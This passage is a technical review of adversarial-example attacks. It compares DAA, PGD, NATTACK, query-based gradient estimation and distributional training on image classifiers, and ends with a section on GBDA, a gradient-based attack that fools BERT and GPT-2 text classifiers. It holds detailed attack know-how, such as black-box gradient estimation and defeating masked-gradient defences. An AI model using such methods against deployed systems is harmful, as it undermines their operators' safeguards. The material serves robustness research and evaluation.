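|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy left, 30 MNIST and CIFAR-10 cases | 60.67% | 46.07% |
| Cases where the attack was best or joint best | 8 | 12 |
| Largest shortfall against the best attack | 49.0 points | 10.7 points |
| Mean accuracy left, 15 Restricted ImageNet cases | 38.44% | 26.91% |

Counting by network is also useful because five budgets on one network are not five independent tests. Averaged over the budgets, DAA beat PGD on one network, was nearly level with it on another (57.4% against 57.3%) and lost on the other seven.

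### Where DAA won

DAA was the sole best attack in four cases, all on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at budgets from 0.25 to 0.35. It tied for first in four other cases, also on MNIST. The ℓ∞-trained network came from MadryLab's MNIST challenge, so DAA won outright only on a model from the collection that Zheng and colleagues had used to develop the attack.

An earlier version of the paper, in which PGD took 40 steps per run, gives these accuracies for that network:

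| Budget | DAA, 1 run | DAA, 50 runs | PGD, 100 runs | PGD, 500 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 0.25 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| 0.3 | 89.5% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.325 | 72.1% | 64.2% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| 0.35 | 19.7% | 11.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% | 23.0% |

At 0.3, the budget the network was trained for, fifty runs of DAA made it misclassify eight more of the 1,000 digits than a hundred runs of PGD did. This 0.8-point lead is close to the 0.70-point lead in the DAA paper. DAA's lead was much larger just above the training budget, where the network's accuracy collapses. At 0.325, DAA caused 67 more misclassifications than PGD with 500 restarts, although PGD computed twice as many gradients. A single run of DAA did slightly better at that budget than a hundred runs of PGD.

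Some of DAA's lead probably came from PGD's short runs. In the final version of the paper, PGD took 150 steps, and average accuracy under PGD across the plain and ℓ∞-trained MNIST networks fell by about two points. Most of that improvement in the attack was probably on the ℓ∞-trained network, because even five times as many restarts had improved PGD by only 0.3 points on the plain one. DAA still won at the same four budgets, but its margin over PGD must have been smaller unless nearly all of PGD's improvement was on the plain network.

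### Where DAA failed

On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, DAA kept up with PGD at some of the smallest budgets and fell far behind at larger ones.

| Network | Smallest budget | DAA | PGD | Largest budget | DAA | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 1/255 | 64.1% | 55.6% | 3/255 | 54.4% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 2/255 | 66.3% | 65.5% | 10/255 | 54.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 2/255 | 66.3% | 62.4% | 10/255 | 54.8% | 18.6% |
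| Restricted ImageNet, plain | 0.25/255 | 74.8% | 74.6% | 1.25/255 | 38.2% | 1.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | 2/255 | 75.0% | 74.6% | 10/255 | 11.6% | 0.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2-trained | 2/255 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 10/255 | 13.8% | 0.4% |

The largest shortfall, 49.0 points, was at 3/255 on the plain CIFAR-10 network, which had no defence; FAB left 5.4% accuracy there. Tripling the budget from 1/255 to 3/255 lowered the network's accuracy by 47 points under PGD but by less than 10 under DAA. An evaluator who had run only DAA might have suspected gradient masking, since the larger budget barely helped the attack.

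DAA also did badly on the plain MNIST network, although it did well on the other two MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.03, DAA and PGD both left the network with 91.9% accuracy. At 0.11, DAA left 26.2%, while PGD left 2.8% in the earlier version of the paper.

On CIFAR-10, one run of PGD left lower accuracy than fifty runs of DAA in all 15 cases, so a lack of restarts does not explain DAA's weaker results. DeepFool, a fast attack that stops at the first misclassification it finds, also left lower accuracy than fifty runs of DAA in 14 of them. It reduced the plain network's accuracy to 19.0% at 3/255.

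These results are hard to reconcile with the DAA paper, in which DAA and PGD were almost level on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein used, a single run at the same budget left 61.2% accuracy with DAA and 30.5% with PGD. Zheng and colleagues' conjecture that a batch of CIFAR-10 images represents the data badly can't explain this gap. If DAA's extra terms contributed little for that reason, DAA would perform about as well as PGD, not 30 points worse.

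### A possible cause

The force between images may have overridden the loss gradient. A small gradient doesn't weaken PGD unless it is so small that rounding error dominates, but in DAA the force can exceed the gradient and reverse the direction of a pixel's change.

Cross-entropy has small gradients when a network is confident. If only the true class y and one rival k have any noticeable probability,

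$$\nabla L=(1-p_y)\,\nabla(Z_k-Z_y)$$

Suppose that the lead of the true class shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero at a perturbation of 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a lead of m requires the components of the logit gradient to average m/24. Multiplying by 1 − p_y gives the loss gradient, which can be compared with the earlier estimate of 0.00005 for the force between CIFAR-10 images:

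| Lead in logits | Probability of true class | Average loss gradient | Compared with the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0014 | 28 times as large |
| 9 | 99.99% | 0.00005 | about equal |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 0.000003 | 16 times smaller |

All three images are equally easy for PGD, which would break each at 2/255. DAA would break the first, but on the third it would move most pixels in directions unrelated to the classifier. A larger budget would not help much, because it would mainly let DAA move further in those directions. This would explain why some accuracies hardly fall as the budget grows, and why DAA does worst on plain networks, which tend to be very confident.

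DAA did almost as badly on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. These networks also seem to have been very confident, though adversarial training usually makes networks less so. When Croce and Hein limited the sum of the pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the largest change, PGD left about 33% accuracy on the ℓ∞-trained network at every budget from 12.5 to 20. FAB, which uses logits, left 8.7% at the smallest of these budgets and 1.3% at the largest. Cross-entropy probably gave PGD no usable direction on about a third of the images.

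The same force might help on MadryLab's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, where the initial gradient seems to be a poor guide. On a plain network, it weakens the attack by overriding a useful gradient.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A badly chosen step size or a mistake in adapting the code to new networks could also have caused the failures. Running the same code with c = 0 would help separate these causes, because DAA should then give the same results as PGD. If accuracy fell to its level under PGD, that would mean the kernel terms caused the failures.

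### How the settings were chosen

Croce and Hein chose PGD's step size by grid search. They tried six sizes, from the whole budget down to a seventy-fifth of it, on the six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from their comparison. For each size, they ran PGD ten times for 150 steps each and kept the best run. A tenth of the budget did best on average under the ℓ∞ norm, so they used that size everywhere.

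They report no such search for DAA. On MNIST they used the parameters from the DAA paper. They give the number of steps and restarts for DAA, but not the weight c, the batch size or whether they ran DAA-BLOB or DAA-DGF. These omissions matter because c and the batch size determine the strength of the kernel terms, and Zheng and colleagues had used different settings for different data sets.

The search gave PGD an advantage, but it can't be the main reason for the gap on CIFAR-10, since DeepFool also beat DAA there without one. Most of the gap must come from DAA itself, as Croce and Hein configured it.

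Zheng and colleagues attribute their different settings to differences in pixel range and network structure, but pixel range alone should not matter for DAA-BLOB. Rescaling pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 makes the loss gradient 255 times smaller. The bandwidth h grows by 255² and the differences between images by 255, so the kernel gradient also becomes 255 times smaller, and the same c gives the same attack. The force in DAA-DGF is not divided by h in this way. Even if λ is rescaled to match, the force becomes 255 times larger while the loss gradient becomes 255 times smaller, which changes their ratio by a factor of about 65,000. Moving DAA-DGF to a network with a different pixel range would therefore require resetting its constant as well.

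Developers may simply copy the constants. The code repository *interval attack* contains a version of the DAA-BLOB step that fixes the weight at 1.1, the value from the main MNIST attack, and runs 20 rounds of ten steps. It also subtracts the kernel gradient instead of adding it, so that images attract each other, as the energy in the DAA paper requires. If its developers took this line from Zheng and colleagues' scripts, the plus sign in the printed formula is only a misprint. That would not affect the estimates in the table above, because they depend on the size of the force, not its direction.

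### Running time

The numbers of steps and restarts also differed, and not always in PGD's favour. The figures below are for one budget. The PGD figures come from the final version of the paper.

| Data set | DAA, steps × runs | DAA, gradients per image | PGD, steps × runs | PGD, gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 200 × 50 | 10,000 | 150 × 100 | 15,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 150 × 100 | 15,000 |
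| Restricted ImageNet | 50 × 10 | 500 | 150 × 10 | 1,500 |

PGD used six times as many gradients as DAA on CIFAR-10, so the 14.6-point difference between their overall means doesn't compare the attacks at equal computation. But a single run of PGD, which needs only 150 gradients, still beat DAA with 2,500 in every CIFAR-10 case.

In the earlier version, Croce and Hein reported that fifty runs of DAA on MNIST took about as long as a hundred runs of FAB. They counted two forward passes and one backward pass for each of FAB's 100 steps, or 30,000 passes for the hundred runs. A hundred 40-step runs of PGD need 8,000. Fifty runs of DAA therefore took nearly four times as long as a hundred of PGD. DAA's gradients account for about 20,000 passes, so the kernel calculations and other overheads may have added the equivalent of around 10,000 more.

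The difference in speed between DAA and FAB is larger when an evaluator wants accuracy at several budgets. One FAB attack covers all five budgets, but DAA has to run again for each, so it takes about five times as long.

### DAA as a default, and DAA after tuning

DAA with untuned settings isn't reliable as the only attack on a new network. In this comparison, it left an undefended network with 54.4% accuracy, while one run of PGD reduced the accuracy to 10.7%. PGD also fell well short of the best attack in some cases. The largest gap was 10.7 points, on the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network at 10/255, where PGD left 18.6% accuracy and FAB left 7.9%.

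DAA can still be useful alongside other attacks, since an extra attack can lower the bound but never raise it. Adding DAA to PGD and FAB would certainly have lowered the bound in four of the 45 cases, those on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. In the other cases, DAA may also have succeeded on individual images that PGD and FAB missed, but the paper reports only the accuracy under each attack.

These results don't rule out a tuned DAA doing better. DAA with c = 0 is PGD, so an evaluator who includes zero among the values tried for each network will do at least as well as PGD with the same steps and starting points. Choosing c on the test images is legitimate, because every misclassification within the perturbation budget is a real failure of the model. But trying six values of c on CIFAR-10, with 50 steps and 50 restarts each, takes 15,000 gradients per image, as many as PGD used in the final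 comparison. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of gradients and compare how many images each causes the model to misclassify. No later independent study seems to have run that test across several networks.

Until someone runs an independent comparison across many models, a precaution that takes little compute is to run PGD once before using DAA on a new network. If fifty restarts of DAA can't match the single PGD run, the evaluator should reduce c or check the code before trusting DAA's figure.

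## Attacks that learn a distribution of perturbations around each input

An attacker can fit a distribution of perturbations around one image and draw adversarial examples from it, whereas DAA perturbs a batch of images jointly. The expected loss under this distribution can't exceed the loss from the single worst perturbation, but fitting the distribution can give the attacker a direction to move in when the model's own gradient is hidden, misleading or undefined.

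### A gradient from outputs alone

An attacker who can submit images and read the output probabilities, but can't see the weights, can't compute the gradient that PGD needs. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated it with natural evolution strategies (NES), an older optimisation method that samples points around the current one. Let μ be the current image and consider the expected loss when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel:

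$$J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2I)}[L(x')]=\int L(x')\,\mathcal N(x';\mu,\sigma^2I)\,dx'$$

In the integral, μ appears only in the Gaussian density, whose formula the attacker knows. Differentiating the density therefore avoids differentiating the model. The gradient of any density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm, which statisticians call the score. For a Gaussian the score is (x′ − μ)/σ², so

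$$\nabla_\mu J=\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x')\,\frac{x'-\mu}{\sigma^2}\Big]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[L(\mu+\sigma r)\,r\big]$$

The attacker draws n noise vectors r, queries the model at each μ + σr, and averages the vectors, weighting each by its loss. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in opposite pairs, r and −r, so any constant part of the loss cancels within each pair instead of adding variance to the estimate.

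Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and let σ = 0.1. The loss at this image is 1, and its true gradient, which the attacker can't see, is (3, −1). Two pairs of samples give the following losses.

| Noise r | Image submitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.60, 0.55) | 1.25 |
| (−1, −0.5) | (0.40, 0.45) | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 1) | (0.55, 0.60) | 1.05 |
| (−0.5, −1) | (0.45, 0.40) | 0.95 |

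The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{4\times0.1}\big[(1.25-0.75)(1,\,0.5)+(1.05-0.95)(0.5,\,1)\big]=(1.375,\;0.875)$$

The sign is right for the first pixel and wrong for the second. A PGD step of 0.01 using these signs raises the loss by 0.02, compared with 0.04 for the true signs. More samples would reduce the error.

Ilyas and colleagues used this estimate in PGD, with momentum, against an undefended Inception-v3 network. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each. The attack produced the target class for 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The usual alternative, changing one pixel value at a time and measuring the effect, would have taken more than 268,000 queries for a single complete gradient, because an image for this network has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values.

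### How NATTACK changes the search

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, kept the Gaussian but changed what the attacker does with the samples. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Draw b noise vectors r_i and compute z_i = μ + σr_i.
2. Turn each z_i into an image with ½(tanh z_i + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. Clip each image to within the budget of the original.
4. Query the model and compute the loss of each clipped image.
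5. Standardise the b losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
6. Move the mean, using the standardised losses L̂_i:

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+\frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^b\hat L_i\,r_i$$

Here η is the learning rate. The loss is the CW loss clipped at zero, so all samples that already fool the model have the same loss. After the last iteration, the attacker draws samples from the distribution until the model misclassifies one. On ImageNet, the vector z has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 components, and the attacker enlarges it to a full image by interpolation. The search space therefore has about 87 times fewer dimensions. The attack learns only the mean, because Li and colleagues choose σ by grid search.

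NATTACK and the gradient-estimation attack both follow the gradient of an expected loss over a Gaussian, so their formulas are closer than the description of NATTACK as an alternative to gradient estimation suggests. With the four samples above, η = 0.008 and no tanh or clipping, NATTACK moves the mean by (0.061, 0.039), exactly the direction of the earlier estimate.

An ablation in the paper also suggests that NATTACK and the attack of Ilyas and colleagues differ in their details. The authors added NATTACK's changes to the earlier attack one at a time, on two defended CIFAR-10 networks. The figures are success rates.

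| Attack | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Stochastic activation pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| Clip the samples before computing their losses | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| Also use the tanh transformation | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| Also standardise the losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

On the first network, the tanh transformation contributed 28.6 of the 48.9 points gained. After all three changes, other differences between the two methods could account for only 0.3 points.

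### Tests on thirteen published defences

Li and colleagues attacked 13 defences from 2018 and 2019, each at the budget its developers had used. Their main white-box comparison was with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues devised for defences that include a step without a useful gradient. The attacker runs that step normally to get the model's output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

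The table lists the percentage of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors. The budget is an ℓ∞ limit except for input transformations, where it is an ℓ2 distance normalised by the number of pixels.

| Defence | Budget | BPDA | Ilyas and colleagues | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 0.031 | 46.9 | 40.3 | 47.9 |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | 0.035 | 48.3 | – | 75.3 |
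| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 76.1 | 42.3 | 91.2 |
| Cascade adversarial training | 0.015 | 85.0 | 68.4 | 97.7 |
| Adversarial training with a generator network | 0.031 | 48.9 | 53.7 | 98.3 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.031 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 100 |
| Thermometer encoding | 0.031 | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0.031 | 100 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Random self-ensemble | 0.031 | – | – | 100 |
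| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Guided denoiser | 0.031 | 100 | – | 95.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.031 | 100 | 45.9 | 96.5 |
| Input transformations | 0.05 (ℓ2) | 100 | 66.5 | 100 |
| Pixel deflection | 0.015 | 97.0 | 8.5 | 100 |

Of the 12 defences with a BPDA figure, NATTACK did better on seven, equally well on three and worse on two. The largest difference was 49.4 points, on the network trained with a generator.

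That difference reflects the weakness of the white-box attack, BPDA, as much as the strength of NATTACK. On the same network, ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by changing individual pixels, succeeded on 76.4% of images, compared with BPDA's 48.9%. ZOO also beat BPDA on cascade adversarial training, by 96.1% to 85.0%. A white-box attacker could have run ZOO too, so BPDA was well short of the best white-box attack on both defences. NATTACK exposed the weaknesses of these defences with one general method, whereas BPDA has to be adapted to each.

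Several of the defences use randomness, such as dropping activations or resizing the image at random. An attacker who draws perturbations until the first misclassification can understate the robustness of such models. The attack's perfect scores against stochastic activation pruning and random self-ensemble may therefore overstate how often a single chosen image would fool the model.

NATTACK's standard settings were 600 iterations of 300 samples, or up to 180,000 queries per image. Li and colleagues then tuned the learning rate and sample size for images on which the attack had failed. NATTACK generally needed fewer queries than the attack of Ilyas and colleagues on the six defences for which they plotted query counts. With stochastic activation pruning, it needed fewer only at success rates above 80%.

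The number of queries depends heavily on where the search starts. Li and colleagues trained a second network to predict a good starting mean from the original image. Against the ImageNet defence that resizes and pads images, with 40 samples per iteration, this raised the attack's success rate from 82% to 91.9%. The average time per successful image fell from 70.8 to 48.2 seconds, but BPDA took 3.5 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with stochastic activation pruning, NATTACK took 29.4 seconds and BPDA took 33.3.

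### Why smoothing can help

Some defences make the loss a step function of the input. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, so a small change has no effect until the pixel crosses a threshold. The exact gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Suppose that the loss is 0 when a pixel is below 0.6 and 1 above it. At 0.5 the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, about 16% of samples fall above the threshold, and the expected loss has a gradient of

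$$\frac{1}{0.1}\times\frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 2.42$$

so the attacker moves up. With σ = 0.001, the threshold is 100 standard deviations away, every sample has a loss of 0, and the estimate is zero again. The noise has to be about as wide as the flat region.

Smoothing also flattens small ripples in the loss. For example, suppose a loss rises with slope 1 but has a sine wave of amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.02 added to it. The wave's slope reaches 3.14, so the exact gradient often points the wrong way. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the wave by exp(−k²σ²/2), where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. With σ = 0.01, the wave's steepest slope falls to about 0.02, while the underlying slope stays at 1.

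NATTACK's noise is wide by this standard. Near a mid-grey pixel, σ = 0.1 before the tanh transformation is about 0.05 in brightness, more than the usual budget of 0.031, so over half of the first samples for such a pixel are clipped. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) instead used σ = 0.001 for the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which brings that attack close to estimating the local gradient. This difference in σ alone could make the two attacks behave very differently on a staircase.

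### Why it wastes effort when gradients are accurate

On a smooth loss, the exact gradient is available from one forward and one backward pass. A sampled estimate costs hundreds of queries and is still poor. If the loss is roughly linear and every one of d pixel values matters equally, b independent samples give the right sign for a pixel with probability of about Φ(√(b/d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For b = 300 and d = 3,072, this is

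$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{300/3072}\big)\approx 0.62$$

A signed step that is right on 62% of pixels and wrong on 38% raises the loss by only about a quarter as much as an exact step. This calculation assumes the attacker removes the constant part of the loss, as pairing or standardising does. It doesn't apply exactly to NATTACK because it is based on signed steps.

The adversarially trained network in the NATTACK tests classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so NATTACK's success rate of 47.9% leaves an accuracy of about 45.5%. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) report an accuracy of 45.33% after 100 steps of PGD on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, which is probably the same network. PGD thus did about as well with 100 gradients as NATTACK did with 180,000 or more queries, although the NATTACK figure comes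 from only 1,000 images.

Dong and colleagues also attacked a network of their own with SPSA, which estimates the gradient in almost the same way but draws each component of the noise as +1 or −1. They ran 100 iterations:

| Attack | Samples per iteration | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 256 | 60.67% |
| SPSA | 512 | 58.10% |
| SPSA | 1,024 | 55.82% |
| SPSA | 2,048 | 54.37% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 50.03% |

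Even with about 205,000 samples per image, SPSA left accuracy 4.3 points higher than PGD did. Each doubling of the number of samples lowered accuracy by less than the one before. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which proposes a different defence, accuracy under SPSA also converged to accuracy under PGD as the batch grew to several thousand.

The black-box form is still a useful check for gradient masking. But if it breaks no images that PGD missed, that is only weak evidence against masking, because the attack may need more queries.

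*GreedyPixel* (2025), which proposes a greedy black-box attack, cites two later methods that learn distributions of perturbations. One transfers part of a conditional distribution to the target model, and the other learns from the attack's history in the low-frequency part of the image. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares general-purpose optimisers on the same attack problem. If such an optimiser does well, fitting a distribution may be only one of several workable ways to search without gradients.

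### A distribution fitted with the model's gradients

Dong and colleagues wanted a distribution for a different reason. They were concerned that a network trained on the output of one attack may learn to resist only that attack, so they trained on samples from a distribution of perturbations around each image. They call the method adversarial distributional training (ADT). Their basic version generates a perturbation δ as

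$$\delta=\varepsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The tanh keeps every pixel's change within ε. The attacker learns a separate μ and σ for each pixel. Because δ is a smooth function of μ and σ, the attacker can pass the model's gradient back through each sample to these parameters. This reparameterised gradient varies much less between samples than the score-function estimate does.

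The white-box version smooths out ripples, but unlike the score-function estimate, it can't recover a direction from a loss that is flat between jumps. In the example with a threshold at 0.6, the model's gradient is zero at practically every sample, so the average is zero. The score-function estimate is 2.42 because it uses the losses themselves.

If the attacker maximises only the expected loss, the best distribution puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, and ADT becomes ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prevent this collapse by adding the distribution's entropy H, which measures how spread out it is:

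$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}[L(x+\delta,y)]+\lambda H(p)$$

If p could take any shape, the solution would be proportional to exp(L/λ). For three perturbations with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5, setting λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.77 and an expected loss of about 2.1. Lowering λ to 0.1 puts practically all the probability on the third perturbation and raises the expected loss to 2.5. The entropy term thus makes the perturbations more varied but the attack somewhat weaker.

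On an ordinary network, the samples varied more than PGD's. Over 100 test images, the Euclidean distance between two samples averaged 1.95, compared with 1.56 between two PGD runs from random starts. If every pixel were perturbed by the full budget, these distances would mean that two samples' perturbations differ in sign on 31% of pixel values, and two PGD perturbations on 20%.

The printed entropy term seems too strong to produce a good attack. It sums over all 3,072 pixel values, and λ is 0.01. For a pixel halfway to the edge of its budget, the entropy pulls μ towards zero with a force of 0.01, while the loss pushes it outward with a force of about 0.0002, if the loss gradient is near 0.01 per pixel as estimated earlier for CIFAR-10. Since the attack nevertheless performs about as well as PGD, the code may average the entropy over pixels instead of summing it. The paper does not include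 this calculation, and anyone reimplementing the attack should first determine whether the entropy is summed or averaged.

### The white-box distribution against PGD

Dong and colleagues tested three versions of the method as attacks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. EXP fits μ and σ separately for each image. EXP-AM trains a generator network to predict them, and IMP-AM trains a generator that turns random noise directly into perturbations. The table shows accuracy under each attack. The 100-step PGD column comes from a separate test in the same paper.

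| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | EXP | EXP-AM | IMP-AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
| PGD adversarial training | 50.03% | 49.40% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 50.36% |
| ADT with EXP | 52.18% | 51.69% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 52.82% |
| ADT with EXP-AM | 51.95% | 51.26% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 52.72% |
| ADT with IMP-AM | 52.28% | 51.23% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 52.48% |

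The paper calls EXP slightly stronger than 20-step PGD, and it was stronger on all four defended networks. But EXP averages the gradient over ten samples at each of its 20 steps, so it computes 200 gradients per image. PGD with 100 steps computes half as many, yet it reduced accuracy more than EXP did on all four networks. More steps would probably not help EXP much, since Dong and colleagues found that it converges within a few iterations.

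EXP is close to PGD with gradients averaged over noise, because Dong and colleagues update the distribution with the Adam optimiser but set both of its memory parameters to zero. Each update is then practically the learning rate times the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. The step sizes are also similar. A first step of 0.3 from μ = 0 moves a pixel's central perturbation by tanh(0.3), or 29% of the budget, and their PGD step is 25%.

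The generators are much faster once trained, because they produce a perturbation without a separate search for each image. They were weaker than 20-step PGD on every network, and they failed to fool the undefended network on more than 9% of images.

The paper also includes a network trained by feature scattering, which would have been a more revealing target. Its accuracy was 68.81% under 100-step PGD but 37.45% under a feature attack, which pushes the network's internal representation of an image towards that of an image from another class. PGD had therefore overstated the network's robustness by at least 31 points. Dong and colleagues didn't report their distributional attacks on this network, so the comparison covers only networks on which PGD already worked well.

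### Whether distributional training made networks more robust

The networks trained with ADT were somewhat more robust under every test in the paper. Under the strictest measure, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands all the white-box attacks, including PGD, the CW loss and the feature attack.

| Data set and budget | PGD training, worst case | ADT with EXP, worst case |
|---|---|---|
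| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.26% | 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 24.49% | 27.13% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 4/255 | 73.38% | 75.55% |

Black-box attacks left all the CIFAR-10 networks with higher accuracy than white-box attacks did, so they gave no sign of gradient masking.

Other researchers had found that stopping adversarial training early and choosing a suitable weight decay made ordinary PGD training considerably more effective. When Dong and colleagues retrained their networks with these settings, the gain shrank. Under a 100-step PGD attack, accuracy was 54.20% with PGD training and 55.01% with EXP, a gain of 0.81 points instead of 2.29. With IMP-AM the gain was 0.23 points, or 23 test images. Most of the original advantage may therefore have come from correcting a weakness in the baseline's training.

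The paper reports only PGD results for these retrained networks, without AutoAttack results or the worst case over several attacks. Accuracy under AutoAttack is often more than 0.81 points lower than under PGD, and the gap varies between networks. One could say that distributional training made the ADT networks more robust than a well-trained baseline only if they stayed ahead under AutoAttack. Training with EXP was nearly five times slower than ordinary PGD training because it used five samples per step, but the generator versions were nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

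### Distributions over words

Text poses a different problem. A text classifier reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't add 0.01 to a token. PGD's small steps have no direct equivalent. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, get around this by optimising probabilities, which do vary continuously. Their attack, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), gives each position i in the text its own distribution over the whole vocabulary:

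$$\pi_i=\mathrm{softmax}(\Theta_i)$$

The matrix Θ has one row for each position and one column for each token in the vocabulary. At the start, the original token has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. In a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a score of 15 gives the original token a probability of 99%, and a score of 12 gives it 84%.

Drawing a token is still a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. Guo and colleagues replace the draw with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores, divides the results by a temperature and applies the softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, but the weights still change smoothly with Θ. The classifier then receives a weighted average of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. If "worry" has weight 0.9 and "hell" has weight 0.1, the input at that position is 0.9 times the vector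 for "worry" plus 0.1 times the vector for "hell".

The attacker adjusts Θ for 100 iterations, using ten samples in each. The objective combines a margin loss with penalties for text to which a language model assigns low probability and for drifting from the original meaning. The attacker then draws real tokens from the distribution, up to 100 times, until the classifier makes a mistake. This step is necessary because the classifier's output may differ between real tokens and averages.

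Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on three language models, GPT-2, XLM and BERT, using 1,000 texts per task. On news, encyclopedia and review classification, accuracy fell from 87.6–99.2% to 0.1–7.6%. They also optimised distributions on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 draws from each on BERT, using only BERT's predicted labels. The table compares both attacks with BERT-Attack, an earlier method that queries the classifier to guide word substitutions. The numbers in parentheses measure similarity to the original text, where 1 means the two texts' embeddings point in the same direction.

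| Task | BERT, no attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% (0.82) | 8.8% (0.69) | 10.6% (0.63) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% (0.92) | 2.6% (0.83) | 5.1% (0.77) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% (0.92) | 8.5% (0.92) | 11.4% (0.86) |

GBDA's attack from GPT-2 needed 107, 43 and 116 queries to BERT on the three tasks, while BERT-Attack needed 213, 273 and 454. These counts exclude the thousand or so gradient samples that GBDA first computes on GPT-2 for each text.

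On Yelp, accuracy was lower under the attack prepared on GPT-2 than under the one with full access to BERT, but the GPT-2 attack had ten times as many draws and changed the texts more. GBDA penalizes changes using weights the attacker chooses and sets no fixed budget, so its accuracy figures are not robust accuracy in the sense used for images. A lower figure may come from a better search or from larger changes.

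Some changes may alter the correct answer. In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Guo and colleagues list as a success an attack that replaced "no" with "varying" in a claim that there is no assigned limit for pesticides in water. The classifier switched from contradiction to entailment, and a careful reader might well do the same. A small enough perturbation budget largely prevents this on images, but for text, someone has to check that the original label still holds before counting the example as a classifier failure.

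GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Gradient-based attacks on text can also work without learning a distribution. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) proposes a white-box attack based on gradient projection, which is closer to PGD, and uses GBDA as its baseline.

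## What each attacker must know

PGD and DAA both need the model's weights, and DAA also needs other labelled images. NATTACK needs only the model's output scores, which it uses to learn a distribution of perturbations.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add a grey-box attacker between white-box and black-box, who might know a model's architecture but not its weights. They also divide black-box attacks by what the model returns. A score-based attacker sees the model's confidence in each class, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares examples on a substitute model and may not need to query the target.

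| Attack | Weights and gradients | Output scores | True label | Other labelled inputs | Substitute model | Cost per image in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 5,000 gradients (100 steps, 50 runs) |
| DAA | yes | yes | yes | yes, 99 to 199 | no | 10,000 gradients (200 steps, 50 runs) |
| W-PGD (shared budget) | yes | yes | yes | yes, all that share the budget | no | 50 gradients |
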